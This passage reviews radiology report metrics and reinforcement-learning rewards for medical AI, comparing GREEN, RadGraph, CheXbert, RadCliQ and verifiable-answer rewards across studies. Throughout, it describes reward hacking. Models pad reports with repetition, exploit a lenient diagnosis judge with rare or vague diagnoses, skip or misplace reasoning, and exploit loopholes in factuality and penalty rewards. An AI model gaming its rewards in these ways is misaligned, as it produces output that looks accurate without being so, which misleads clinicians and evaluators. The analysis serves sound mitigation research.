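Most published figures pool all 200 reports, which can make a score look better than it is. A complicated X-ray tends to produce both a long report and many errors, so a score can correlate with error counts just by tracking how hard the case is. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) found that report length alone had a τ of 0.55 with the radiologists' error counts. On another dataset, *RadOT-Eval* (2026) found that a count taken only from the reference report correlated with total errors at 0.47, ahead of RadCliQ (0.34) and RadGraph F1 (0.29).

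Schwartz and colleagues therefore compared only candidate reports for the same X-ray. This also better indicates how a score would behave as a reward in GRPO, which compares only reports on the same image. The table shows their results alongside the pooled results and those from Xu and colleagues' dataset of 624 model-written reports. A positive τ means that higher-scoring reports tended to have fewer errors.

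| Score | ReXVal, pooled (Ostmeier and colleagues) | ReXVal, same X-ray (Schwartz and colleagues) | Model-written reports, pooled (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| CheXbert F1 | not tested | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | not tested | 0.11 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

GREEN ranks first in every column. RadCliQ's 0.61 is too favourable, because its developers fitted its weights to these same 200 reports. When Schwartz and colleagues used each score to compare two reports on the same X-ray, GREEN rated the one with fewer errors higher 74% of the time, compared with 65% for RadGraph F1, 59% for CheXbert F1 and 45% for BLEU-4, which is no better than chance. BLEU may be somewhat more useful in other settings. When Xu and colleagues compared reports within each study, it reached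 0.15, not far behind GREEN's 0.20.

The scores also differ in which errors they detect. In the same-X-ray test, RadGraph F1 ranked reports by false findings fairly well (67%) but did no better than chance on missing findings, while CheXbert F1 did better on missing findings (64%) than on false ones (56%). On the model-written reports, CheXbert F1 tracked omissions well, but reports with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more significant errors overall. For these reports, no score reliably tracked location errors like the one in the wrong-side report.

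Plain error counts match radiologists better than GREEN's ratio does. The number of errors that GREEN's model finds, significant or not, has a pooled τ of 0.79 on ReXVal. *RadMatch* (2026), a newer method that matches reports finding by finding, also reaches 0.79 there, but only 0.52 on the model-written reports. ReXVal seems too easy to separate the best methods. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also points out that the radiologists recorded how many errors were significant but not their reasons, so ReXVal can't be used to train a scoring method to recognise why an error matters.

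A metric that agrees with radiologists on plausible reports may still score bad ones wrongly. Schwartz and colleagues compared the scores of an empty report and one written by the model MAIRA-2 on 150 studies. BERTScore rated the empty report higher 91% of the time, CheXbert F1 21%, GREEN 11% and BLEU-4 1%. CRIMSON, a newer metric that agreed with radiologists slightly more often than GREEN in the same-X-ray test, rated the empty report higher 55% of the time. A policy can produce empty reports during training, so the reward has to score them sensibly.

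### From test to reward

In 2019, Liu and colleagues, working on X-ray reports, and Zhang, Merck and colleagues, working on summaries, built rewards from programs that extract a fixed set of findings. Miura and colleagues (2021) added natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Delbrouck and colleagues (2022) then used the overlap of RadGraph's entities and relations as a reward. The CheXbert reward that Lu and colleagues used in 2026 therefore resembles the 2019 designs.

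All these rewards treat a missed pneumothorax, which can kill within hours, like any other missed finding. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, add weights for severity. Their reward covers the Impression, the part of a report that states the conclusions:

r = Σ w_c · (TP_c − FN_c − FP_c)

The sum runs over the conditions c. TP_c is 1 if both Impressions include the condition, FN_c is 1 if only the reference does, FP_c is 1 if only the generated report does, and each is otherwise 0. The weight w_c is larger for dangerous conditions such as pneumothorax. Du and colleagues do not give their weights, but illustrative values are 3 for pneumothorax and 1 for effusion. If a patient has both, a report that mentions only the effusion scores 1 − 3 = −2, and one that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 3 − 1 = 2. With equal weights of 1, both reports would score 0.

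The weight w gives pneumothorax a larger share of the total reward, but it does not make the model report one on weaker evidence, because the formula penalises a false alarm as much as a miss. If the model estimates the probability of a pneumothorax as p, reporting it gives an average reward of w(2p − 1) and leaving it out gives −wp. Reporting therefore gives the higher reward whenever p is above one third, whatever the weight. To lower that threshold, the formula would need to penalise misses more than false alarms.

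The evidence that the severity reward helps is mixed. F1 on the Impression was 0.368 with a basic reward for wording and clinical content, and adding the severity reward lowered it to 0.359. It rose to 0.394 only when Du and colleagues also added a consistency reward, which is 1 if every condition in the Impression also appears in the report's description of the image, and 0 otherwise. F1 counts all conditions equally, so these figures cannot show whether the model missed fewer dangerous ones. Severity weighting has better support as a way of testing reports. *CRIMSON* (2026) found that weighting errors by severity brought its counts closer to radiologists' counts of significant errors on ReXVal.

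Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, let the user choose between missed and false findings. Their clinical reward is

R = λ · precision + (1 − λ) · recall

where precision is the share of reported CheXbert labels that are right, recall is the share of the reference's labels that the report includes, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient has four findings. A cautious report names two, both correctly, so its precision is 1 and its recall 0.5. An inclusive report names all four plus two false ones, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. At λ = 0.3 the inclusive report wins by 0.90 to 0.65, and at λ = 0.8 the cautious one wins by 0.90 to 0.73.

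During training, each example gets a random λ, which is also given to the model as an input. A hospital could set λ low for screening, where missing disease is the main worry, and high for confirming a diagnosis, without training a new model. In tests, precision rose and recall fell steadily as λ increased. F1 peaked at λ = 0.3, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.656. At λ = 0 the clinical reward has no penalty for false findings, so the lowest settings should be used with care. Because precision and recall both come from CheXbert labels, no setting of λ would penalise the wrong-side report.

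### What the reference report leaves out

All these comparisons treat the reference report as the truth, but it is one radiologist's text. If the radiologist and the model both overlook a small fracture, comparing their reports cannot reveal the error. If the model correctly reports a fracture that the radiologist missed, the fracture counts as a false finding, and training makes such reports less likely.

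Radiologists also write with earlier scans available and use phrases like "unchanged" or "again seen". A model that receives only the current image has no information about what changed, but GREEN counts a missing comparison as an error, so the model can avoid the penalty only by guessing. Gundersen and colleagues used test reports without references to earlier scans. Chen and colleagues left such references in their training data and acknowledge this as a limitation.

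RadRef, a score developed by Schwartz and colleagues, does not use a reference report. Instead, an image-reading model estimates the probability I that each of 69 findings is present. A report scores I − 0.75 for asserting a finding, 0.25 − I for denying it, and 0 for not mentioning it. These values are then weighted by clinical relevance and the model's confidence. Among the pairs of reports on the same X-ray that RadRef could rank, it agreed with the radiologists on 73%, about as often as GREEN, which requires a reference report.

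RadRef relies on the image model instead of the radiologist. With a smaller image model, agreement fell to 43%. Even with the better one, 23% of radiologists' own reports scored below zero, which is worse than an empty report. Some of those reports may have been poor, but nobody checked them independently. RadRef also does not score whether a finding is on the correct side.

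## What does training on each report score produce?

A score can rank finished reports fairly well and still make a poor reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including kinds of report its designers did not anticipate. Most experiments use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 377,000 chest X-ray images and their reports from a Boston hospital. The studies differ in their starting models, algorithms and amounts of training as well as their rewards, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

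### GREEN and BERTScore as judges

Hein and colleagues had their starting model, CheXagent, write four reports for each of 80,000 examples. They scored each report against the radiologist's and made a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. One set of pairs used GREEN, which counts matched findings and errors, and another used BERTScore, which measures word similarity. They then trained the model on the pairs with DPO and four related algorithms.

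Training with GREEN made the reports longer. CheXagent's reports averaged 56 words before training, close to the radiologists' 58. After DPO on GREEN's preference pairs, the version with the best GREEN score averaged 140 words, and most of the added text was repetition. Under GREEN's formula, repetition can raise the score. A report with two matched findings and one significant error scores 2/3. If the report repeats both correct findings and GREEN's model counts them again, the score rises to 4/5, though a doctor would learn nothing new.

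Hein and colleagues therefore defined a length-controlled score:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(L, 1)

where L is the report's length in words divided by the length of the reference report. If the padded report is 1.6 times as long as the reference, its score drops from 0.80 to 0.50. Taking the maximum of L and 1 means that a report gains nothing by being shorter than the reference.

To save computing time, the team kept the pairs selected using plain GREEN and used LC-GREEN only to choose between training settings. Choosing the settings this way was enough to remove most of the extra length.

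| Algorithm | Average words, settings chosen by GREEN | Average words, settings chosen by LC-GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO with a length term | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

The preferred reports were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, by 6.9% under GREEN and 5.8% under BERTScore. DPO can magnify this small bias by an amount that depends on the settings. A team that picks its settings by GREEN will tend to pick the ones that magnified the bias most. Choosing settings by a score therefore also optimises that score, even if the training loss never includes it.

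CheXbert F1, which compares 14 labels, allows a fairer comparison because neither judge used it. CheXagent's average over four versions of this score was 47.9 before training. After training, the best average was 51.7 with GREEN's pairs and 54.6 with BERTScore's, and all five algorithms did better with BERTScore's. This is surprising because GREEN agrees with radiologists much better than BERTScore does. Hein and colleagues suggest that training exploited GREEN's flaws more than BERTScore's.

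The order reversed with CheXagent-2, a stronger model. Its score rose from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN and fell to 55.0 with BERTScore, though most of the individual changes were within statistical noise. A radiologist also marked correct and incorrect statements in reports on three X-rays. The marks seemed to favour GREEN, but three cases are too few to be conclusive.

### One model, four rewards

Gundersen and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison because they trained the same model, RadVLM, with the same algorithm, GRPO, on four different rewards. RadVLM had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on more than a million image-text pairs. GRPO then compared eight reports for each image. One of the rewards, GLEU, is similar to BLEU. The table gives all scores except RadCliQ out of 100.

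| Reward | RadCliQ (lower is better) | GREEN | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 1.14 | 29.1 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 0.86 | 32.7 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 0.93 | 33.1 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.92 | 33.7 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 1.20 | 23.5 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 93 |

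The team chose RadCliQ as the reward for their main model. The GREEN score, which was not part of that reward, rose from 29.1 to 32.7 while the reports became shorter, so padding cannot explain the gain.

RadVLM still trailed other models on rare findings. Its micro F1 of 57.0 was the best in the comparison, but micro F1 pools all the labels, so common findings dominate it. Macro F1 averages the separate F1 scores for the 14 labels, so a fracture counts as much as an enlarged heart. RadVLM's macro F1 was 33.4, well below the 39.2 of another model, LLaVA-Rad.

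Gundersen and colleagues also applied the RadCliQ reward to Qwen3-VL, the general model that RadVLM is built on, with no radiology fine-tuning beforehand. Its RadCliQ score improved from 1.67 to 1.05, better than RadVLM's 1.14 before reinforcement learning. Its micro F1 rose from 35.3 to 47.4, but its macro F1 rose only from 20.4 to 22.3. The model had apparently learned to write like a radiologist and to report common findings, but had improved little on rare ones.

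A version of RadVLM that wrote out its reasoning before the report reached a RadCliQ of 0.87 and a GREEN score of 32.9, about the same as the version without reasoning. The reasoning examples used to train it may partly explain this. A larger model wrote them with access to the correct report, so they may justify a known answer rather than show how to find one.

RadGraph F1 was the only reward that did harm. Reports shrank to less than half their length, and both CheXbert scores fell far below their starting points. RadGraph F1 itself rose less than it did with any other reward. Part of the reason is that Gundersen and colleagues trained on the complete version of the score but tested with the partial version. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes three versions. The simple version compares the text and label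 of each entity. The partial version also checks whether the entity has a link to another, and the complete version checks the type of the link and what it points to.

A strict version of F1 could favour short reports, because an extra statement raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching the reference is more than about half the current F1. If a few stock sentences, such as "the heart is normal in size", already earn an F1 of 0.5, another statement needs more than a 25% chance of matching. A description of a faint shadow in one lung may well fall short of that, because the radiologist would have to use the same terms with the same links between them. The policy then scores higher by leaving the shadow out. This would explain why the CheXbert scores fell along with the length, but it is an inference from the formula, and the team did not test it.

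*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning* averages the three versions of RadGraph and combines the result with rewards based on CheXbert. There is some evidence that RadGraph needs to be paired with such rewards. *EditGRPO* (2025) rewarded RadGraph and RaTEScore, another score based on medical terms, in an experiment on IU-Xray, a small collection from Indiana University. CheXbert macro F1 fell from 5.3 to 3.6. Adding CheXbert micro F1 to the reward raised macro F1 to 6.1 but slightly lowered the other scores. All these figures are so low that the differences might not hold up elsewhere.

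Other work has since used RadCliQ as a reward, but the score is slow to compute. Gundersen and colleagues ran 32 copies of it in parallel. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the same reward for a comparison model. It avoided scoring new reports throughout training by drawing four reports per image from the starting model.

### Findings first, wording later

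Lu and colleagues rewarded findings directly. Their reward is

r = F1 + γ · BLEU-2

where F1 compares the CheXbert labels of the two reports and γ sets the weight of the wording. They tried the reward with γ at zero, with γ at 0.25 throughout, and in two phases, with γ at zero first and 0.25 later.

| Training | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| F1 only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
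| F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, then F1 and BLEU-2 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Rewarding F1 alone halved BLEU-4. A low BLEU-4 is not bad in itself, but a reward based on only 14 labels does not constrain the rest of the report, including whether the sentences are readable. The two-phase reward restored BLEU-4 without lowering F1.

The difference in F1 is only 0.006, too small to show that mixing the rewards from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style, as Lu and colleagues conclude. The two-phase reward has a clearer advantage in wording. *RadAgent* (2026), which describes a system that reads chest CT scans by calling a series of specialised tools, gives some independent support for adding rewards in stages. When the developers rewarded a sensible order of tool calls from the beginning, report quality suffered because the reward discouraged the system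 from trying different sequences early on, so they phased the rewards in.

The results of Lu and colleagues also show how much models with the same CheXbert score can differ on other measures. They used the CheXbert score as the reward and trained one model on all their images and another on a selected fifth of them. Both reached a CheXbert F1 of 0.516, but the model trained on all the images scored higher on GREEN (0.311 against 0.258) and RadGraph F1 (0.289 against 0.231). Lu and colleagues take the equal F1 scores as evidence that the smaller set is enough, but training on it lowered the other two scores.

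### The case for rewarding BLEU-4

In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) rewarded BLEU-4, which measures only wording. They had also tried CheXpert F1, which uses the same 14 labels as CheXbert F1 but extracts them with an older program. Training on it collapsed early every time. They say this was because the score differed widely between reports on the same X-ray, which made the updates noisy.

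That explanation is doubtful. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so widely spread rewards do not by themselves produce larger updates. Lu and colleagues selected images on which the predicted labels varied most, and trained successfully on a very similar reward. Batch size is a more likely cause. Guo and colleagues used batches of 8 with four reports per image, and Lu and colleagues batches of 64 with eight reports per image. With so few reports, one wrongly extracted label can change which report the update favours.

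Incoherent text can score well on RadGraph F1. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a sensible report on a normal chest X-ray scored 0.50, while a jumble of medical terms beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scored 0.75. The sensible report scored higher on BLEU, at 0.167 against 0.029 for the jumble.

The example proves that the score has this flaw, but not that training leads a model to exploit it. The model that Guo and colleagues trained on RadGraph F1 seems not to have done so. Its BLEU-4 rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123, and would probably have dropped if the reports had turned into strings of terms. Its CheXpert F1 also rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480. RadGraph F1 was therefore a weak reward here, but not a harmful one. The model trained on BLEU-4 scored much higher, with a BLEU-4 of 0.143 and a CheXpert F1 of 0.506.

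Guo and colleagues also checked whether BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 would push the policy in the same direction. Before reinforcement learning, a report's two scores were both above or both below its group's averages 75.6% of the time, and the same report out of four scored highest on both 61.9% of the time. Chance would give roughly 50% and 25%. After training on BLEU-4, the figures were 80.5% and 78.2%.

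This agreement seems to conflict with Schwartz and colleagues' finding that BLEU-4 is no better than chance at identifying which of two reports on the same X-ray has fewer errors. But Schwartz and colleagues compared BLEU-4 with radiologists' error counts, while Guo and colleagues compared it with another automatic score. Schwartz and colleagues also used only candidate reports that had been close matches on some automatic measure, whereas a policy's own samples may include plainly wrong reports, which BLEU-4 would detect more easily.

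### Why the studies disagree

RadGraph F1 badly damaged the model of Gundersen and colleagues and slightly improved that of Guo and colleagues. Several differences in the set-up could account for this:

- **KL penalty.** Gundersen and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01, and Guo and colleagues a weight between 0.05 and 0.12, which kept their policy closer to its starting point.
- **Resets.** Every three epochs, Guo and colleagues returned the policy to the version that had scored best on separate validation images. That score consisted mostly of wording measures, including BLEU, which penalises short reports. A policy whose reports had shrunk by half would probably not have survived a reset.
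- **Training reports.** Guo and colleagues left out reference reports of under 30 tokens, so the policy had fewer cases in which a very short report was a good match.

Any of these might have prevented the collapse, but neither study varied them one at a time. The resets also make the comparison of rewards in *REVA-PO* less fair, because choosing versions by their wording favours a model trained on BLEU-4.

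Training on RadGraph F1 may produce either short, safe reports or strings of terms, depending on how strictly the version used checks the links between entities. The complete version counts an entity only if its links also match, so a jumble of terms should score low, while a short, safe report scores well. A looser version gives credit for the terms alone, which leaves more room for stuffing reports with terms.

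The disagreement over wording scores and clinical scores has more to do with the starting model. The prompts in *REVA-PO* already give the policy a list of likely findings from a separate disease classifier, so a reward for wording can help it phrase and place those findings. The model of Lu and colleagues had no such list and started from a much lower F1, so there was more to gain from rewarding the findings.

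The starting model cannot be the whole explanation, because BERTScore and GLEU also worked well for RadVLM, which had no classifier. The successful rewards all depend on most of the text. To match a radiologist's report word for word, a model has to mention the findings too. RadCliQ belongs in this group because BERTScore is one of its components. A reward that depends on only part of the report can rise while the rest gets worse, as the wording did under CheXbert F1. GREEN covers more of the report than CheXbert does, but its formula does not penalise repetition.

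*SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that turns each sentence of the generated and reference reports into a vector and finds the closest sentence in the other report. It then averages the distances in both directions, so missing and unsupported sentences both lower the reward, and sentence order has no effect. Across three models and two datasets, GRPO with rewards of this kind produced average relative gains of 6.8% in BERTScore, 7.8% in RadGraph F1 and 4.5% in CheXbert F1. Padding could still raise the reward slightly, because restating a well-matched sentence in slightly different words lowers the average distance.

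Wording rewards may look safer in these studies than they are, because neither they nor CheXbert F1, the most common test, would do much to detect when a report puts a finding on the wrong side of the body. The GREEN results for RadVLM are more reassuring, because GREEN counts wrong locations as errors and RadVLM's score rose with both wording rewards.

### Invented references to earlier scans

None of these rewards can correct a fault that models copy from the reference reports, such as mentioning earlier scans that the models were never given. In an example from Hein and colleagues, the trained CheXagent-2 reported small effusions that the original model had missed, but it also described the heart as "enlarged but stable", which implies a comparison with an earlier scan.

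Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used preference pairs to remove this one fault. They took about 20,000 radiologists' reports containing the letters "compar", as in "compared", and had GPT-4 go through them line by line:

1. A line with no reference to an earlier scan stayed as it was.
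2. A line that made sense without the comparison was rewritten, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present".
3. A line that meant nothing without the earlier scan, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", was deleted.

DPO used the edited report as the preferred output and the original as the rejected one, so it trained the model away from text that a radiologist had written. A reward for similarity to the reference could not do this.

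Most lines in such a pair are identical, and only the edited ones matter. The team therefore also tried a weighted loss, which multiplies the log-probabilities of the unchanged lines by a number γ (unrelated to the γ of Lu and colleagues). With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with γ = 0 the loss ignores the unchanged lines. Identical lines already largely cancel in the DPO loss, which limits the effect of the weighting, but they do not cancel completely because an edit changes the context for every line after it.

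DPO reduced the number of lines referring to earlier scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while clinical accuracy scores held steady. Banerjee and colleagues counted these lines using a list of keywords drawn up with radiologists, so they may have missed unusual phrasings. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans when preparing the preferred reports in the training pairs, so many of those reports still contained references that the training was meant to suppress.

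## What does rewarding the correct final answer teach?

Report scores reward a model for resembling a radiologist's text, but for some medical tasks a program can check the answer itself, because someone has already recorded the right exam option, the patient's diagnosis, or whether a scan is appropriate under a guideline. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no reward model and no new rankings from doctors. But the program can verify only the final answer. These models usually write out their reasoning first, and the standard reward does not depend on whether that reasoning is true.

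### The usual reward

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLM-R1*, trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions about scans. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and a single letter between another. The reward is

r = format + accuracy

The format reward is 1 if all the markers appear exactly once with nothing outside them, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy reward is 1 for the right letter alone, 0.5 for the right answer with extra text, and 0 for anything else. The format reward matters because the program cannot find the answer without the markers.

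Once the model has learned the format, every output earns the format point, so only the letter changes the reward. Suppose the model writes six outputs for one scan, and four have the right letter. Their rewards are 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 0.71 and each wrong one −1.41. It reinforces all four right answers equally, whether their reasoning is careful, false or empty. In one output that Pan and colleagues show, the reasoning about a spine MRI is a single sentence saying that the model will analyse the image. The letter was correct, so this output would earn the full reward. With four options, a random guess would also earn it a quarter of the time.

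### Checking answers in free text

One way to make guessing harder is to remove the options. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, did this for a successor to the HuatuoGPT chatbot:

1. They collected 192,000 exam questions and dropped the easy ones, the short ones and those without a single clear answer.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the rest as open questions, which left 40,000.
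3. For half of these, GPT-4o wrote out reasoning and revised it until the answer matched the key. The model learned to imitate the successful attempts.
4. For the other half, the model wrote its own answers, GPT-4o compared them with the key, and PPO trained the model on the result.

A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.1. An answer with no reasoning before it gets 0, so the model cannot increase its reward by skipping the reasoning.

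The judge is necessary because medicine has many names for the same thing. A program that matches the answer key's exact wording would reject "heart attack" where the key has "myocardial infarction". On 200 hand-checked cases, GPT-4o's verdicts during reinforcement learning were right 94.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for exact matching, so about one reward in 18 was still wrong.

The version with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) averaged 55.4 across seven medical test scores before training, 59.8 after imitation and 63.9 after reinforcement learning. The 70-billion version averaged 70.3, 71.0 and 73.4. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from the 20,000 fresh questions rather than from the method, since Chen and colleagues did not try imitation on all 40,000. Reinforcement learning helped more when the model had first learned to reason at length. It added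 3.6 points for a model that wrote 712 tokens per question, 2.6 for one that wrote 281, and 1.1 for one that answered directly.

The diagnosis in a patient's record can also serve as the answer key, but models can exploit a judge that is too lenient. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case, which raised the chance of a match, or gave diagnoses so broad that they fitted many diseases. To discourage vague answers, its reward penalises those that also match diagnoses doctors considered and rejected for the same patient. For example, if doctors rejected asthma and a blood clot in the lung before settling on pneumonia, "lung disease" is penalised because it fits all three.

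### Models that read images

The strongest evidence for this reward over supervised fine-tuning comes from the image models. Pan and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 600 MRI questions. *Med-R1* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used the same starting model and a similar reward, but trained a separate version on each of eight image types and tested every version on all eight. The training sets ranged from about 3,700 to 25,500 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

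| Model and test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Answer and format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVLM-R1, MRI | 61.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| MedVLM-R1, CT | 50.7 | 54.3 | 70.3 |
| MedVLM-R1, X-ray | 53.0 | 34.0 | 69.0 |
| Med-R1, average of eight image types | 38.1 | 54.1 | 69.9 |

When MedVLM-R1 was trained on MRI, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning did about equally well on MRI, but reinforcement learning did better on images unlike the training set. Supervised fine-tuning left the model worse at X-rays than before, and not far above the 26% that guessing would give. Reinforcement learning may have done less damage because it strengthens answers the model already gives, and because a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Med-RLVR* (2025) reports the same pattern for a text model with 3 billion parameters, where reinforcement learning matched supervised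 fine-tuning on familiar exam questions and beat it by 8 points on unfamiliar ones.

Med-R1's average of 69.9 overstates how well the training transfers, because it includes each version's score on the image type it was trained on, which was always above 92. Without those scores, the average is about 66.

Many of the questions are also easy. One is whether a chest X-ray shows lungs, a bladder, a brain or a heart. Another offers stomach ulcer, nerve compression, cord pathology and liver cirrhosis as possible answers for an MRI of the spine, so recognising the spine rules out two of them. MedVLM-R1 ruled out those two, then picked the correct remaining option without giving a reason.

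Lai and colleagues also trained a version that earned the accuracy point only if it wrote no reasoning. This version did better, averaging 72.5, and fell behind only on ultrasound. They suggest that the model reasons badly about medical images because it learned to reason on everyday material. A simpler explanation is that naming an organ or an image type takes little reasoning. Either explanation would fit with reasoning having helped HuatuoGPT-o1, because its exam cases require combining several facts and the model had first imitated worked examples.

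Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, extended the reward to open-ended answers about images. According to MBZUAI's *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor* (2026), an article from the developers' university, the reward has four parts:

- a language model's verdict on whether the answer matches the key
- the similarity between the answer and the key, after a network has turned each into a vector
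- a format check
- a check that the model has named the type of image, such as CT or MRI, before reasoning about it

When the developers used only one reward, the model learned to raise it without giving useful answers. Using the verdict and the similarity score together can partly offset the weaknesses of each, because text that the judge wrongly accepts may still differ greatly from the answer key. But the similarity score, like BERTScore, probably drops little when an answer places a finding on the wrong side of the body.

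The team trained models with 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters on 51,000 examples. The largest averaged 73.6% over 17 test sets, and the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. The compared models differ in much more than their rewards, so the results show that the training recipe works but not how much the reward contributed.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

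A model can choose the correct answer through reasoning that would alarm a doctor. In an example from Lai and colleagues, Med-R1 is given a CT scan of the abdomen and writes that the abnormality is "not immediately clear". It then mentions a large dense mass that might suggest urinary stones, and correctly chooses urinary stones over pneumonia, sinusitis and osteoporosis.

In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how rewarding only the final answer affects a model's reasoning. They trained a text model with 3 billion parameters on questions from US licensing exams, with and without first training it to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Two language models then counted the supported and unsupported medical claims in its answers.

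| Training | Accuracy (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 6.38 | 0.69 |
| Answer and format reward | 50.4 | 6.85 | 1.21 |
| Clinical-R1 reward | 52.4 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Imitation, then answer and format reward | 51.1 | 11.09 | 0.81 |
| Imitation, then Clinical-R1 reward | 53.1 | 12.95 | 0.76 |

Rewarding the correct final answer raised accuracy by 8 points but also raised the number of unsupported claims by three quarters. Unsupported claims rose from about 10% to 15% of all claims counted. No doctor checked these counts, but the same rise appeared on two other sets of questions.

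Gu and colleagues present their own reward as covering accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness. The formula is

r = 10 · accuracy + structure + 0.5 · consistency

The structure reward is 1 if the model separates a quick first impression, a careful analysis and a conclusion, and 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the analysis. The consistency reward is the share of usable tokens, which discourages the model from switching languages. Neither faithfulness nor comprehensiveness has its own reward, so a conclusion that refers back to an invented lab result scores the same as one that refers to a real one.

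The structure reward still seems to help. Accuracy has ten times the weight, but when all five outputs in a group give the right letter, differences in structure determine which ones GRPO reinforces. In the table, the reward increased supported claims and slightly reduced unsupported ones. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 reduced unsupported claims more, but the final model, Clinical-R1-3B, still made more of them per answer than the untrained model. The unsupported share fell to about 6% because Clinical-R1-3B made many more claims overall.

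### Penalties for missing reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to stop two tricks seen in *Med-RLVR*, which were stating the answer where the reasoning should be and putting the reasoning outside its markers. Their reward is

r = correctness − 0.5 · P_answer − 0.3 · P_structure

P_answer measures how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies only above a threshold. P_structure applies when too many words come before the reasoning marker. Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format and 0 for a wrong one.

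If a model guesses correctly and its "reasoning" has a similarity of 0.8 to a stock phrase, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. That is less than it would receive for a correct answer with real reasoning, but more than the 0 it would receive for careful reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. A model could also avoid the penalty by padding its reasoning, because the program compares the reasoning as a whole with each phrase, and extra text lowers the similarity.

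| Model and questions | Accuracy without → with penalties | Violations without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same exam | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Llama, unfamiliar questions | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Qwen, same exam | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| Qwen, unfamiliar questions | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.20 |

The penalties helped Qwen but not Llama on unfamiliar questions. With 200 test questions per set, most of the accuracy differences are too small to interpret. The violation rate is also a weak test, because Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same rules they used as penalties. Fifteen people preferred the trained Llama's answers, but they were comparing it with the original Llama, not the one trained without penalties.

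### Rewarding agreement with an expert

A more demanding approach compares the content of the reasoning with something a specialist wrote. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, used radiologists' reports for this. Their model has 7 billion parameters and answers questions about chest X-rays. It first learned from 1.2 million questions with answers and 59,000 with reasoning that GPT-4o had drawn from reports. During reinforcement learning, the questions with reports carried a third reward beside format and accuracy:

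factuality = observations in the reasoning that the report supports / all observations in the reasoning

Fan and colleagues scored reasoning from 0 to 1 by averaging this measure with two others, completeness and relevance. The untrained model scored 0.349. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer left the score at 0.343, so it did not teach the model radiological reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to roughly 0.44, and adding the answer reward raised it to 0.512. Adding the factuality reward raised it only to 0.525, so it is hard to agree with Fan and colleagues that such rewards are "critical". Answer accuracy rose from roughly 0.68 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.71 in the final model.

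The factuality reward also has a loophole. If the report does not mention a structure, the program counts a statement that the structure is normal as correct, on the assumption that radiologists skip normal findings. A model with one right observation and one wrong one scores 1/2. Adding three statements that unmentioned structures look normal raises its score to 4/5 without correcting the wrong observation.

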